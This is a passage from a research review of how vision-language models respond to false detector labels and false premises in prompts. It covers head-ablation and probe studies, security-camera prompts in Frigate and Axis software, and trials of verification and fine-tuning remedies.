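The researchers then chose one router head and one promotion head for each source, multiplied each head's output by ten, and tested whether its effect carried over to other collections. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three of the five collections. CUB-Color pairs bird photos with captions that give the wrong colour.

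| Collection and question | Unaltered | Router head × 10 | Image head × 10 | Caption head × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC, image | 91.7 | 95.2 | 96.3 | 73.5 |
| Pascal VOC, caption | 86.0 | 92.3 | 55.0 | 96.3 |
| CIFAR-10, image | 34.5 | 44.5 | 47.5 | 24.8 |
| CIFAR-10, caption | 98.3 | 98.1 | 90.5 | 99.3 |
| CUB-Color, image | 59.4 | 60.8 | 63.1 | 40.3 |
| CUB-Color, caption | 78.1 | 73.2 | 43.5 | 95.6 |

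The heads chosen on Pascal VOC had broadly the same effects on other datasets. The main exception was the router head on CUB-Color, where it made the model worse at reporting captions. The router head also didn't eliminate the preference for text on CIFAR-10, where the model still got more than half of the questions about the image wrong.

Strengthening the image head reduced the model's accuracy at reporting the text of Pascal VOC captions from 86.0% to 55.0%. A model has to report both sources to flag an error, so strengthening this head might stop it from adopting false detections but make it correct them silently and flag them less often. A router head might be more suitable, but it depends on a question that names a source, and "Describe the scene" doesn't clearly name one. Hua and colleagues didn't test free descriptions or flagging.

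### Prompts that overstate the number of objects

*Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) comes closer to testing elaboration, because the models had to describe the image. The researchers used CountBench, a set of 491 photos for testing how well models count. They first asked how many objects of some kind a photo showed, and kept the cases the model answered correctly. They then asked the same model to describe one to five more objects than the photo showed, for example four waterlilies in a photo of three.

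When the photo showed two to four objects, the three models tested usually gave the true number, but they still repeated the prompt's false number in roughly 20% to 40% of cases, mostly when it was too high by only one. With more than four objects, they largely stopped correcting the false number and repeated it in as many as 80% to 90% of cases. The size of the error hardly mattered at that point, and one answer described 59 cats in a photo of nine.

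The researchers attribute this to the models' confidence. When asked directly for the number of objects, the models gave the right answer a high probability for up to four objects but a lower one beyond that, even though they had counted correctly. These probabilities correlated moderately with following the prompt in Janus-Pro (0.46) and Qwen2-VL (0.37), but weakly in LLaVA-OneVision (0.1).

Some answers also invented details of the extra objects, even though the models had counted the same objects correctly just before. One model described a third pair of leggings as white and without a pattern, and another answer added two empty wineglasses to the two full ones in the photo. A prompt for 52 glasses led to an answer with a grid of 13 rows and 4 columns.

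A false detection in an empty driveway raises the count from zero to one, a case the experiment didn't test. The results for small counts suggest that a model should easily notice the difference, but they also show that models are worse at resisting an error of one than larger errors. It is also easier for a model to invent an extra wineglass than a person, because the photo already shows what the wineglasses look like.

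### Removing the heads that copy the prompt

To find out which heads were responsible, the researchers ablated each head in turn. They replaced its output at every position with its average over all $T$ positions,

$$\tilde{o}_t = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{s=1}^{T} o_s,$$

which removes whatever the head carries about particular words or patches. They ranked the heads by how often this changed the false number in the answer to the true one. A single head in the first layer of LLaVA-OneVision did so in 49% of the cases in which the model had followed the prompt. The researchers then ablated the top three heads together in Qwen2-VL and the top ten in the other two models. For comparison, they ablated the same number of random heads from the same layers. The table gives the percentage of answers with each number.

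| Model | False number, unaltered | False number, random heads ablated | False number, top heads ablated | True number, unaltered | True number, top heads ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 42.6 | 37.8 | 1.4 | 45.7 | 77.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 56.5 | 54.6 | 3.2 | 37.7 | 70.7 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 64.1 | 58.3 | 10.2 | 30.5 | 70.9 |

The false number almost disappeared, and random ablation had little effect. This is much stronger evidence than a probe can give, because it shows that these particular heads help carry the false number into the answer. Not every hallucination was corrected, though. The share of answers with neither the false nor the correct number rose from 5–12% to 19–26%, partly because some descriptions gave no number.

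The scoring also doesn't distinguish between answers that point out an error in the prompt and answers that correct it without comment. After ablation, one answer began "The image shows two pairs of leggings", which is right but doesn't mention that the prompt had asked for three. The ablation can therefore stop a model from inventing objects without making it tell the user that the prompt was wrong.

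Many of the heads are in the first layer, before the model has done much to combine text and image. LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL use different vision encoders but share the language model Qwen2, and five of their top ten heads are the same. This suggests that the copying comes mostly from the language model, so a better vision encoder alone might not remove it.

Ablating the same heads also reduced hallucinations about colour. The prompts named a false colour, for example by requesting a description of a purple banana when the photo showed a yellow one. The rate at which the models accepted the false colour fell from 99.0% to 4.8% in LLaVA-OneVision, from 79.7% to 20.3% in Qwen2-VL, and from 85.2% to 44.6% in Janus-Pro. Because the researchers had chosen the heads on the counting task, the colour results are a better test of whether the heads have a general role.

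The side effects were small on the tasks they tried:

- POPE accuracy stayed the same or rose by one point.
- On MM-Vet, a broader test of image understanding, two models lost between one and two points and the third barely changed.
- In a task that told the model to repeat a true sentence about the image, Qwen2-VL fell from 100% to 96% and the others didn't change.

Like the tests of warnings to distrust tools, these tests don't show whether the altered model would also disregard a correct report of something it had overlooked. Ablating three heads in Qwen2-VL corrected 67% of its hallucinations, but removing ten corrected only 3%, apparently because it interfered with the model's ability to write an answer.

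### Film clips with one false detail

Nguyen, Gao and colleagues (2026) compared what models represent with what they report in *Senses Wide Shut*. They tested models that take video, sound and text on 500 film clips of one to five minutes. Each clip had one question about something visible and one about something audible, and each question had a true version and a version with a false detail. For example, one question asked about the colour of a woman's dress at the moment when a man faced someone in a maroon polo shirt. The false version changed only the shirt's colour, to blue. The answer options always included "The visual detail in the question is incorrect" and a matching option for sound, so a model could flag the error by choosing a letter.

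The table gives each model's percentage of correct answers when the premise about something visible was true, and the percentage of false premises it rejected. The last two columns give the accuracy of probes at telling true premises from false ones, where guessing would score 50%. Nguyen and colleagues had no access to the hidden states of Gemini 3.1 Pro, the only proprietary model.

| Model | Right, true visual premise | Rejected, false visual premise | Rejected, false audio premise | Probe, visual | Probe, audio |
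|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLA | 71.0 | 6.8 | 0.0 | 79.0 | 67.7 |
| OmniVinci | 75.4 | 6.6 | 0.0 | 78.9 | 66.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 64.4 | 16.0 | 0.6 | 77.7 | 67.0 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 56.6 | 9.0 | 6.6 | 78.7 | 69.5 |
| Uni-MoE-2.0-Omni | 74.8 | 9.0 | 0.0 | 76.7 | 65.6 |
| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 66.0 | 13.8 | 0.6 | 99.8 | 100.0 |
| Video-SALMONN-2 | 69.8 | 16.2 | 0.0 | 80.7 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 40.6 | 72.8 | 23.6 | 79.8 | 65.0 |
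| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.2 | 94.0 | 48.6 | – | – |

Seven of the eight open models rejected at most 16.2% of the false visual premises, although probes could identify most of them. Nguyen and colleagues call this a representation-action gap and argue that the models have more trouble acting on the mismatch than detecting it.

Gemini rejected nearly all the false visual premises, but it also rejected some true ones. It answered 49.8% of the true versions wrongly, so it rejected at most that share of them. Its rejection rate was therefore at least 44 points higher for false premises than for true ones, which means that it did distinguish between them. For Qwen3-Omni, the minimum difference calculated the same way is only 13 points.

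### How much the probes show

The probe results are weaker than they look. A classifier that used only the words of the question, with no video, scored 73.4% on visual premises and 71.4% on audio ones. False details evidently leave clues in the wording, perhaps because some shirt colours are more common than others. Nguyen and colleagues tried to remove such clues from the hidden states, and the table gives the results after this step. (Before it, an easier version of the test produced the paper's headline accuracy of up to 86%.)

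The probes did worse than the word-based classifier on audio premises and, excluding Baichuan-Omni-1.5, beat it by only three to seven points on visual premises. The removal step may also have left some clues behind, because its text model was worse than the classifier at spotting false premises. Baichuan's near-perfect scores came from its second layer. Both versions of a question use the same clip, so such high accuracy that early is probably an artefact, and Nguyen and colleagues leave it out of some comparisons.

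A study of detections could avoid this problem by pairing the same line, "person, 0.82", with photos that do and don't contain a person. The text would then give no clue about whether it matched the photo, much as in Hua and colleagues' experiment.

Asking the models directly gives more reason for doubt. When Qwen2.5-Omni had to say whether a visual description was true, it accepted 95.4% of the true descriptions and rejected 5.8% of the false ones. When it also had to explain its answer, the figures were 17.6% and 92.2%. The two percentages add up to about 101 for the first prompt and 110 for the second, while random answers would give about 100. Asking for an explanation mostly changed the model's bias from answering "true" to answering "false". Either the model can't use what its hidden states contain, or they contain less about the video than the probe results suggest.

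Two further measurements support the first explanation. In six of the open models, a probe for false premises of both kinds was most accurate in the middle layers, at 70% to 72%, and fell to between 63% and 66% in the last layer. Some of the information therefore seems to disappear before the model answers. Among the seven models that rarely rejected anything, the correct rejection was the second most likely option for 23.0% of false premises, compared with 15.2% when the premise was true.

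Nguyen and colleagues also used a probe's output to adjust the models' answers. When the probe indicated a false premise, they made the two rejection options more likely. Averaged over the eight open models, rejections of false premises rose from about 11% to 54%, while correct answers to questions with true premises fell from about 65% to 52%. The gain shows that the hidden states contain useful information, but some of the gain could come from clues in the wording. The researchers present the method as a diagnosis rather than a finished remedy.

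### The trace of an object that isn't there

A small experiment published online in July 2026 looked for traces of absent objects in LLaVA-1.5-7B. The experimenter showed the model 39 photos without a lamp and asked whether each contained one, and the model answered "Yes" every time. The experimenter ranked the 32,000 words and word pieces in the model's vocabulary by how strongly the hidden states at the image positions pointed to them, with 1 being the strongest.

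| Object | Median rank |
|---|---|
| In the photo | 16 |
| Absent, but named in the question | 111 |
| Absent and not named | 430 |

Naming the lamp produced a signal at the image positions, but a much weaker one than a visible object did. The model could also use this difference to choose the right object when the question offered a choice, such as "a lamp or a dog". It did so in 75 of 78 attempts, or 77 by a more lenient count.

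If a detection report works the same way, the word "person" might leave a faint trace of a person in the model's representation of an empty driveway, and a probe might distinguish that trace from one left by a real person. But the study tested only one old model, on 39 photos and 13 kinds of object. The model also answered "Yes" whenever there was a lamp, so its answers didn't depend on the image. That is unusual even for LLaVA-1.5, which wrongly answered "Yes" for only about 9% of absent objects in Shang and colleagues' test. The result may therefore reflect the exact wording or set-up more than a general failure to use the image.

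### Larger models and stronger expectations

Most of these experiments used open models with around 7 billion parameters, because researchers need access to the hidden states and the calculations take a lot of computing power. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues, 2026) included models with up to 72 billion. It tested conflicts between the image and what the model had learned in training, such as a photo of a blue banana, with no false claim supplied in text.

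Researchers compared each model's hidden states for a photo of a banana altered to look blue with those for a photo of a normal yellow one. In most models, the difference was about as large when the model favoured "yellow" as when it favoured "blue", so a failure to register the colour is unlikely to explain the errors. To test whether the colour information affected the answer, they replaced the hidden states for the blue banana with those for the yellow one partway through the calculation. This switched 60% to 84% of the answers from the visible colour to the expected one. Replacing only the hidden state at the last position switched at most 1%, because the colour information was still spread across the image positions.

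Larger versions of some models relied more on the image. The larger version of InternVL2 favoured the visible colour over the expected one in 87% of cases, compared with 58% for the smaller version, and Qwen2-VL rose from 75% to 96%. LLaVA-1.5 stayed at 91%. Larger models may therefore be better at using visual evidence, at least when it conflicts with their own expectations. A detector's false report differs from such an expectation because it is presented as evidence about the particular photo, and a false tool message still badly misled the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL. No study appears to have examined a model's hidden states while it processed a false detector report.

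## Observations from camera systems in use

Camera software already sends images to vision-language models along with a detector's labels, and some developers publish their prompts. The prompts show what a model would have to do when a detection is false, but not how models respond in practice. Evidence of that comes mostly from users' anecdotes, which rarely include the detector's output.

### Frigate's prompt for a detected object

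Frigate is an open-source program that records video from security cameras and runs an object detector on it. When the detector finds an object, Frigate tracks it from frame to frame. After tracking ends, or earlier if the owner prefers, Frigate puts the detector's label in a prompt and sends the prompt, with images of the object, to a vision-language model the owner has chosen. Frigate uses the model's answer as the object's description.

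The default prompt in Frigate's *Object Descriptions* starts with "Analyze the sequence of images containing the {label}". If the detector reports a person in an empty driveway, the prompt describes the images as "containing the person". It then tells the model to focus on the person's "likely intent or behavior", including why they are acting this way and what they might do next, rather than on their appearance or surroundings. It doesn't mention a detector or include a confidence score.

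This false presupposition leaves little room for a correct answer. The model could write that it sees no person, but describing a wet, empty driveway would go against the instruction not to focus on the surroundings. Only an invented account of what the person is doing and why would provide everything the prompt asks for. If the detector mistook a swaying branch for a person, the model could interpret the branch's movement as pacing. In experiments with similar questions, small open models often described objects that they correctly said were absent when asked directly. Nobody seems to have run such an experiment with Frigate's prompt.

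Owners can write a separate prompt for each kind of object, but Frigate's example prompts are also written as if the label is right. One for a front-door camera starts with "Examine the person in these images" and, if the person is carrying a package, asks where it came from or is going.

A false description can also remain after the alert, because Frigate stores descriptions and lets owners search them. If the model invents a man in a dark hooded jacket, that description could turn up weeks later when the owner searches for someone dressed that way. Some owners also send the descriptions to their phones. The user guide *Frigate + Generative IA (GenAI) + Telegram Notifications* explains how to do this with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

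### Frigate's prompt for reviewing an event

Frigate can also have a model review a whole event, which may involve several objects. According to Frigate's *Review Summaries*, the model returns a title, a description of the scene, a short summary, a confidence from 0 to 1 and a threat level from 0 to 2. The title and short summary appear in notifications.

For these reviews, the software writes the detector's labels, without scores, into a list called "Objects in Scene". As of April 2026, Frigate's prompt instructs the model to "Only describe objects explicitly listed" in that list and not to mention others "even if visual patterns suggest them". An earlier version also ended with "Do not hallucinate additional objects", but the developers had deleted that sentence by late March, in Frigate's *Refactor Review GenAI Prompt*. The restriction seems meant to stop the model from inventing things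 itself. One stated purpose of an earlier change, Frigate's *Improve Review Summary Prompt*, was to make the model accurate and stop it from completing a narrative.

A little set notation shows what the restriction can achieve. Let $I$ be the objects in the images, $D$ the objects on the detector's list and $M$ the objects the model describes. The prompt requires $M \subseteq D$, meaning that everything the model describes must be on the list. It follows that

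$$M \setminus I \subseteq D \setminus I.$$

The left side contains the objects the model hallucinates, and the right side contains the detector's false positives. A model that obeys the prompt therefore can't add a nonexistent object that the detector didn't report, but it can describe any of the detector's false positives. Preventing both would require $M \subseteq D \cap I$, so that the model describes only objects that are both listed and visible. The prompt does limit the model to actions it can see, which is a reason to leave false positives out. But it includes no instruction for a listed object that isn't in the image, and the answer has no field for reporting one.

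The restriction also stops the model from correcting the detector's misses. If the detector lists only a car while someone is trying the car's door handle, the prompt explicitly prohibits the model from describing the person, so a model that obeyed would leave out the most important thing in the video.

The March change made the prompt rely more on the list in another way. Frigate can recognise people by name, so the list may include "Joe" rather than "person". The instructions for the title used to tell the model to use such names "when you visually observe them", but now tell it to "always include subject names". If any object on the list has a recognised name, the software also sets the threat level to 0 after the model has answered. If Frigate mistook a stranger for Joe, the threat level would therefore be 0 even if the model had rated the event as suspicious.

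Frigate's default rules assign level 1 (suspicious) to any unidentified person in a driveway between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m., whatever they are doing. If the detector falsely reports such a person at 2 a.m. and the model accepts the report, the rules call for a suspicious rating even if the model describes nothing unusual.

Frigate can then combine suspicious events into a report, for example after a vacation. It sends the model only the written descriptions, without images, so the model can't check whether a reported person was really there. The prompt also includes an instruction to use events from other cameras as context, with the example of a delivery truck that explains a person at the door. If a false detection of a person coincided with a real truck, the report could describe a "delivery person".

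Frigate's developers revise these prompts often, so the wording may have changed since April. Version 0.18 had reached its first release candidate by the end of August 2026, after the changes listed in *0.18.0 Beta 3*.

### Notes from the tracker

The development version of Frigate's *Review Summaries* describes a new option that puts notes from the object tracker before each image. The notes record when the tracker first detected an object and when the object started to move, turned around, stopped or disappeared.

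The developers tested this on video of a person taking three waste bins to the kerb one at a time. A model called gemma4 described a single trip on every attempt when it had only the images, but consistently described several when it also had the notes. Models in the Qwen3-VL family already handled such sequences well and gained little from the notes.

The notes were right in this test and corrected a mistake. But the result shows that a tracker's text can change a model's account of what happened in a video. If the detector mistook a moving shadow for a person, the notes could describe that person appearing, walking and turning around, which is more detail than "person" alone provides. The developers don't report a test with false notes, or how many attempts they made with true ones.

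### Reports from Frigate's users

In a discussion of the 0.15 beta on Frigate's GitHub page, one user wrote that Gemini Flash did "an amazing job of detecting false positives", mainly for people. The user said the model reported no person in the frame whenever the detector raised a false alarm. This account is encouraging because it describes false detections in a working system. It is also plausible because Gemini 3.1 Pro, a later and probably stronger model, rejected nearly all the false visual premises in Nguyen and colleagues' test.

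The word "whenever" is hard to take literally, though, because a false alarm is easier to notice when the description says no person is visible. If the model had invented a man in a jacket, the description would have looked like any other, and the user might never have checked the image. The user also gives no counts, doesn't quote the prompt and doesn't say whether the model ever reported no person when one was there.

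Another user in the discussion had the opposite complaint, but about real objects. The descriptions suggested that this user was stealing packages from their own porch and that passing cars were about to pull into the driveway. These errors resemble elaboration because the model invented intentions, but the person and the cars were there, so the errors don't show that a model would also invent a person.

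The developers found the answers to prompts about intent "relatively poor and vague", although a third user found them useful. The default prompt is still about intent. All of these reports are anecdotal and come from a version of Frigate that is now three releases old.

### Axis's sample prompts

Axis, a maker of security cameras, publishes sample code called *AI-enriched object insights* that works in much the same way. The camera tracks an object, classifies it and saves a representative image. The code then selects a prompt based on the most likely class. The prompt for a human is an instruction to analyse "the person in the image" and give their estimated age, hair type, clothing and accessories in JSON.

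When the camera reports a person who isn't there, this prompt asks the model to describe that person's hair and clothes, rather than their intentions as Frigate's default prompt does. The camera's data includes a score for each class, but the code neither checks it nor passes it on. A "Human" with a score of 0.3 would get the same prompt as one with 0.88, as long as it was the most likely class. For classes without a specific prompt, the code asks the model to describe the object in the image. That wording also assumes there is an object, but if the camera had mistaken a bush for something else, a model could answer truthfully by describing the bush.

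The prompt for a person doesn't offer "no person visible" as an answer, but the model could add it. In Axis's own example, the model returned the person's gender, which the prompt hadn't requested. Axis also recommends a JSON schema, a fixed format that the software can check. If an operator's schema allowed only hair, accessories, clothing and age, the model couldn't add that answer. The format check also wouldn't catch an invented jacket, because it would be a valid entry in the clothing field.

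In two of Axis's four examples, the camera and the model disagreed about a colour. The camera classed a car as most likely grey, then black, and the model called it brown or bronze. A man on a scooter wore a black or blue top according to the camera and a brown shirt according to the model. The code sends the model only the image and the prompt, without the camera's colours, so these aren't cases of a model overriding a report. The code's output also leaves out the camera's colours, so a user would have to compare the two records to find the disagreement. Axis advises users to validate important results before acting on them.

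### False alerts from Wyze, Ring and Blink cameras

Owners of commercial cameras also receive false descriptions. In May 2026, the Wall Street Journal reporter Scott Calvert described several in an article that also appeared as Hindustan Times' *Are Those Brake Lights or a House on Fire?*

- A Wyze camera in Houston reported that the neighbour's house was on fire. The video showed the red brake lights of a car. The same camera reported a tornado when a funnel-shaped reflection appeared in the window.
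- A Ring camera on Long Island reported that "a dark-colored bear is walking on the paved area". It was a raccoon.
- A Blink camera in Florida reported someone at a sliding glass door, which was the reflection of the owner's niece. It later reported a brown bear, which was the owner sweeping in brown clothes.

The article doesn't establish whether a detector or the describing model made these mistakes. A detector could have labelled the raccoon a bear and the model repeated the label. The model could also have made the error itself, if the detector reported only an animal or the system gave the model no labels. Wyze and Ring told Calvert that their descriptions can be wrong and that they use customers' responses to improve them, but the article doesn't explain how their systems work.

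The wording of the alerts is only weak evidence of whether an error came from the detector or the vision-language model. MSCOCO, a common source of training photos for detectors, has a label for bears but none for raccoons, so a detector limited to its 80 labels might well call a raccoon a bear. It also has no label for tornadoes or fires, and even fewer detectors would have one for the "ninja cat" that the Wyze camera also reported. Those descriptions more likely came from the vision-language model, but the companies may use detectors with very different labels.

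The article also cannot show how common such errors are. It says that the notifications are often accurate, and it describes errors that owners noticed and found alarming or funny. In most of these errors, the camera misidentified something real rather than reporting an object in an empty scene.

### What a log would need to record

To find out what went wrong in a case like the raccoon's, an investigator would need:

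- the exact images the model received, since the saved video may be longer or sharper
- every label, box and score from the detector, with its version and threshold
- the full prompt, with the labels filled in
- the model's name, version and settings, and its answer before any software changed it
- a person's judgement of what the images show, ideally made before reading the description
- the model's answers to the same images without the detector's label

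The last item requires running the model again, preferably several times, because its answers can vary. Combined with the detector's label, it would distinguish the main explanations for the false bear:

| Detector's label | Model's answer without the label | Model's answer with the label | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bear | Raccoon | Bear | The model adopted the detector's error |
| Bear | Bear | Bear | The detector and the model made the same mistake |
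| Animal | Bear | Bear | The model made the mistake by itself |

Frigate can already record much of this. It can save the images it sends to the model, and for event reviews it can also save the prompt and the model's unaltered answer. Version 0.18 displays more of the tracker's scores and can replay recorded video through the detector, which would show whether the detector repeats its error. The development version includes a script for trying other writing styles on saved requests, which an owner could probably adapt to leave out the labels.

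A log of complaints would contain only the errors that someone noticed. To estimate how often a model repeats false detections, people would have to check a random sample of all alerts, including those that looked ordinary. One user in the Frigate discussion reported 2,000 to 3,000 alerts a day, so even a 1% sample would mean checking 20 to 30 a day.

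## Trials of remedies

A remedy that makes a model reject more false reports may also make it reject more true ones, so a fair trial has to measure both. Several trials so far measure only how often the model rejects false reports.

### Asking a model to check the detector

The most direct remedy is to give the model the detections and ask whether they are right. Yang, Yang and colleagues tried this in *Visual-Linguistic Agent* (2024). The model first wrote a caption for a photo, then received the detector's labels and box coordinates as text and was asked whether they were "reasonable based on the scene context". If it flagged a detection as unreasonable, CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text, chose a new label for the contents of the box. In one example, a detector labelled the moon as an orange, the model flagged an orange in the sky as unreasonable, and CLIP changed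 the label to "moon".

On MSCOCO photos, the detector DINO made 1,327 labelling errors. GPT-4o corrected 597 of them (44.9%) alone and 996 (75.0%) when combined with CLIP. Replacing GPT-4o with Claude, Gemini or LLaVA in the combined system changed the number of corrections by at most 17, so CLIP may account for many of them. DINO's average precision rose from 49.5 to 52.1 out of 100.

Yang and colleagues don't count the correct labels that the procedure spoiled. Average precision rose, so the procedure helped more than it hurt overall. But when GPT-4o worked without CLIP, the score that counts only closely fitting boxes fell from 53.9 to 52.3, probably because GPT-4o removed or relabelled some correct detections.

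This check also tests whether a detection is plausible, which is different from whether the object is present. An orange in the sky is implausible, but a person in a driveway isn't, so a model could call "person, 0.82" reasonable without finding anyone in the photo. It might also reject a real object in an unusual place. The errors that Yang and colleagues counted were wrong labels, as when DINO called a dog a horse, and a better label doesn't help if there is no object in the box.

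Ranasinghe, VS and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Scene Understanding for Automatic Target Recognition Using Large Vision-Language Models*, had a detector search for vehicles, many of them military, and sent each box to a vision-language model as a separate image. They write that this procedure can remove the detector's false positives, but they support the claim with one picture and no count. Their prompts also make it difficult for the model to reject a detection. One includes the instruction "Name the specific vehicle", and another lists vehicle types and "novel" as options but omits "no vehicle".

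Another example shows the opposite error. For a real tank in simulated bad weather, LLaVA-NeXT answered "None", and a filter using that answer would delete a correct detection. GPT-4o called the same tank a boat and cited the water around it. The models were also much less reliable at longer distances. GPT-4o's best accuracy at naming vehicles fell from about 74% at 1,000 metres to 36% at 3,000 to 5,000 metres.

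### Why checking differs from describing

The same model can reach opposite conclusions about a photo when asked "Is this detection correct?" and when told "Describe the person." The model can easily answer "no" to the question, but the instruction presupposes a person, so the model can follow it only by describing someone. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, for example, denied 81.5% of plausible absent objects when asked directly but rejected only 64.8% of them when the question presupposed them. A model that rejects a false detection when asked about it may therefore still describe a person who isn't there. Asking whether a detection is correct also can't show whether a model would flag an error unprompted, because the question suggests that there might be one.

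A system can use this difference by running the check as a separate call and requesting a description only if the model confirms the object. Khayatan and colleagues used a similar check to build their test. They gave Qwen2-VL-7B the part of the photo inside Grounding DINO's box and a description of the whole photo. The model confirmed a flag that the detector had scored at 0.41 and rejected a handbag. But the same model had written the description, so a mistake in it could carry over into the check.

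The detector's boxes can also influence the model that checks them. In *Cross-Domain Tracker Adaptation Without Target-Domain Labels via Vision-Language Agents* (2026), the model lists the people in a scene before it inspects the boxes, which is meant to reduce this influence. The separation is incomplete because the first images mark the detections with dots.

### False alarms removed and true detections lost

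Suppose a detector produces $N_f$ false and $N_t$ true reports, and a check rejects a share $r_f$ of the false ones and $r_t$ of the true ones. If missing one real object is as costly as $k$ false alarms, the check is worthwhile only if

$$r_f N_f > k\, r_t N_t.$$

The LLaVA-1.5-7B model that Khayatan and colleagues trained rejected 73.5% of false premises and 27.6% of true ones. If it rejected detections at the same rates, it would remove 36 of the garden camera's 49 false reports and 5 of its 18 true ones. The share of correct reports would rise from 27% to 50%, and the check would be worthwhile if missing a dog were less than about seven times as bad as a false alarm. If a dog were in half of the frames, the same detector would produce 25 false and 450 true reports, and the check would remove 18 of the false ones and 124 of the true ones.

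Shi and colleagues propose a default that fits this inequality. If a second call doesn't confirm an object, their rule deletes it in tasks where models mostly report false objects, such as detection, and keeps it in tasks where models mostly miss objects, such as counting in crowded images.

Other recent trials found the same trade-off. In *Fast and Reliable Open-Vocabulary Object Search with Absence Detection from Robot Memory* (2026), a robot searched its stored images for a requested object. Without a visual check, it returned a result for nearly every absent object. When SAM 3, a model that finds whatever a text prompt names, chose the result, the robot did this for only about 8% of absent objects. However, it also found fewer of the objects that were present when the request was longer than a short noun phrase. Combining SAM 3 with a language model avoided most of that loss but left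 false positives at about 22%.

*INSPECT* (2026) tested a program that checks supplied claims against video. Stricter filtering made it accept fewer contradicted claims but also confirm fewer true ones. The program caught 11 of 20 contradicted claims, while Qwen3-VL caught none in either of two set-ups.

Vision-language models also made both kinds of error in *Breaking Déjà Vu* (2026), where they judged whether two photos showed the same place. Conventional software had also accepted 99% of the wrong matches that the models accepted, so a second check of this kind can leave the hardest errors in place. The main drawback was that the models rejected true matches. Gemini and GPT-4.1 tended to reject them because of differences caused by a new viewpoint, such as the number of visible railway tracks. Qwen often cited snow or lighting, despite instructions to ignore them.

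In *Where Does Proposal Selection Fail?*, Ma, Yan and Wu (2026) tested whether a system could pick the box that matched a request, such as "the person not wearing a helmet", or decline if none did. A real detector, Grounding DINO, supplied 300 candidate boxes per image. Their joint accuracy measure counts a right box for a present object and a refusal for an absent one as correct. They trained a small verifier on the model's hidden states to decide when to decline, but asking the model for a yes-or-no answer worked better on every public benchmark with absent objects. The verifier had learned from descriptions paired with the wrong photo, which may have been too easy to reject. The requests came from people, not from a detector, so the result doesn't show how a model would judge a detector's own label.

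### Training on questions about absent objects

Researchers have also tried to change how models answer when the prompt itself is wrong. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Modality Conflict*, define an object conflict between a text $\mathcal{T}$ and an image $\mathcal{V}$ as

$$\text{Obj}(\mathcal{T}) \not\subseteq \text{Obj}(\mathcal{V}),$$

where $\text{Obj}$ is the set of objects in each. A false report of a person in an empty driveway meets this definition. A miss doesn't, because a list that leaves something out can still contain only objects that are in the image. Taken literally, the definition also covers "Is there a ball?" for a photo without one, although that question asserts nothing false.

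Their dataset has 20,000 questions about Visual Genome photos. GPT-4o mini changed an existing question so that it mentioned an object, attribute or relationship that the photo didn't show. For a photo of a hummingbird, one question asks how many fins the fish has. A language model wrote reference answers that point out the error, and people checked the results. Zhang and colleagues set aside 2,000 questions for testing and compared three remedies:

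- *Prompting* asks the model to check whether the image contains the information mentioned in the question.
- *Supervised fine-tuning* trains the model to reproduce the reference answers to 10,000 questions.
- *Reinforcement learning* has the model write its own answers to 1,000 questions. An answer earns +1 if Llama 3.3 70B judges that it means the same as the reference, and −1 otherwise.

The table gives the percentage of answers to object-conflict questions that a GPT-4o judge classed as hallucinated.

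| Model | Unaltered | Prompting | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.9 | 49.5 | – | – |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 66.1 | 65.4 | 66.7 | 53.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 81.2 | 81.3 | 44.4 | 21.6 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 60.9 | 41.7 | 34.0 | 22.2 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 34.4 | 52.7 | 26.5 | 11.1 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 42.3 | 31.5 | 25.0 | 13.6 |

Prompting helped two models, harmed the smallest and barely affected the rest. Reinforcement learning gave the lowest rate for every model that Zhang and colleagues trained, but the training was unstable. InstructBLIP's rate varied widely between runs, and its answers degenerated into repetition, such as stating over and over that the hummingbird photo showed no fish.

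Every question in this dataset contains an error, in both the training and test sets. A model that denied every premise would therefore score almost perfectly, and the training rewards denials without penalising needless ones. Zhang and colleagues looked for side effects on nine general benchmarks. Qwen2-VL-7B changed little on most of them, while InstructBLIP lost a large part of its score on some. But several of these benchmarks are multiple choice and don't let a model reject the question, so they can't show how often a trained model would deny a real object in a free answer.

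### Estimating the conflict before answering

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *CAER*, used an enlarged version of this dataset that pairs each false-premise question with an ordinary question about the same photo. The test set has 4,000 questions, and GPT-5.4 mini graded the answers. The main scores are:

- *Correction rate*: the share of false-premise questions for which the model identifies the error and answers in line with the image.
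- *Hallucination rate*: the share of false-premise questions for which it accepts the premise.
- *Ordinary accuracy*: the share of ordinary questions it answers correctly.
- *Over-refusal rate*: the share of ordinary questions it needlessly rejects.
- *Presupposition-induced failure rate*: the share of photos for which it answers the ordinary question correctly but accepts the false premise.

(Two further scores count guesses from general knowledge and evasive answers to false-premise questions, and another counts photos for which both answers are right.)

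InternVL3-8B answered 69.7% of the ordinary questions correctly but corrected only 22.4% of the false premises. For 52.3% of the photos, it got the ordinary question right and still accepted the false premise. Liu and colleagues conclude that the model can extract the relevant visual information but doesn't use it to judge the text.

Their figures support this less well than they seem to. InternVL3-8B accepted the false premise for 75% of the photos whose ordinary question it had answered correctly, and for 72% of those it had got wrong. Qwen3-VL-8B did so for 32% and 33%, respectively. Whether a model answers the ordinary question correctly is therefore almost unrelated to whether it accepts the false premise, perhaps because it can tell the colour of a dog without checking for a ball. Asking directly whether the absent object was present, as Khayatan and colleagues did, is a better test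 of what a model can see.

CAER, the remedy that Liu and colleagues propose, leaves the model unchanged and adds a router, a small network that estimates the probability of a conflict, $p$. The router finds the words in the question that matter most, uses them to look up the relevant parts of the image and compares the two. It then chooses between two sets of eight trained vectors,

$$P = \begin{cases} P_s & \text{if } p < 0.5 \\ P_c & \text{if } p \ge 0.5, \end{cases}$$

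and the software inserts the chosen set between the image and the question. $P_s$ steers the model towards an ordinary answer and $P_c$ towards a correction.

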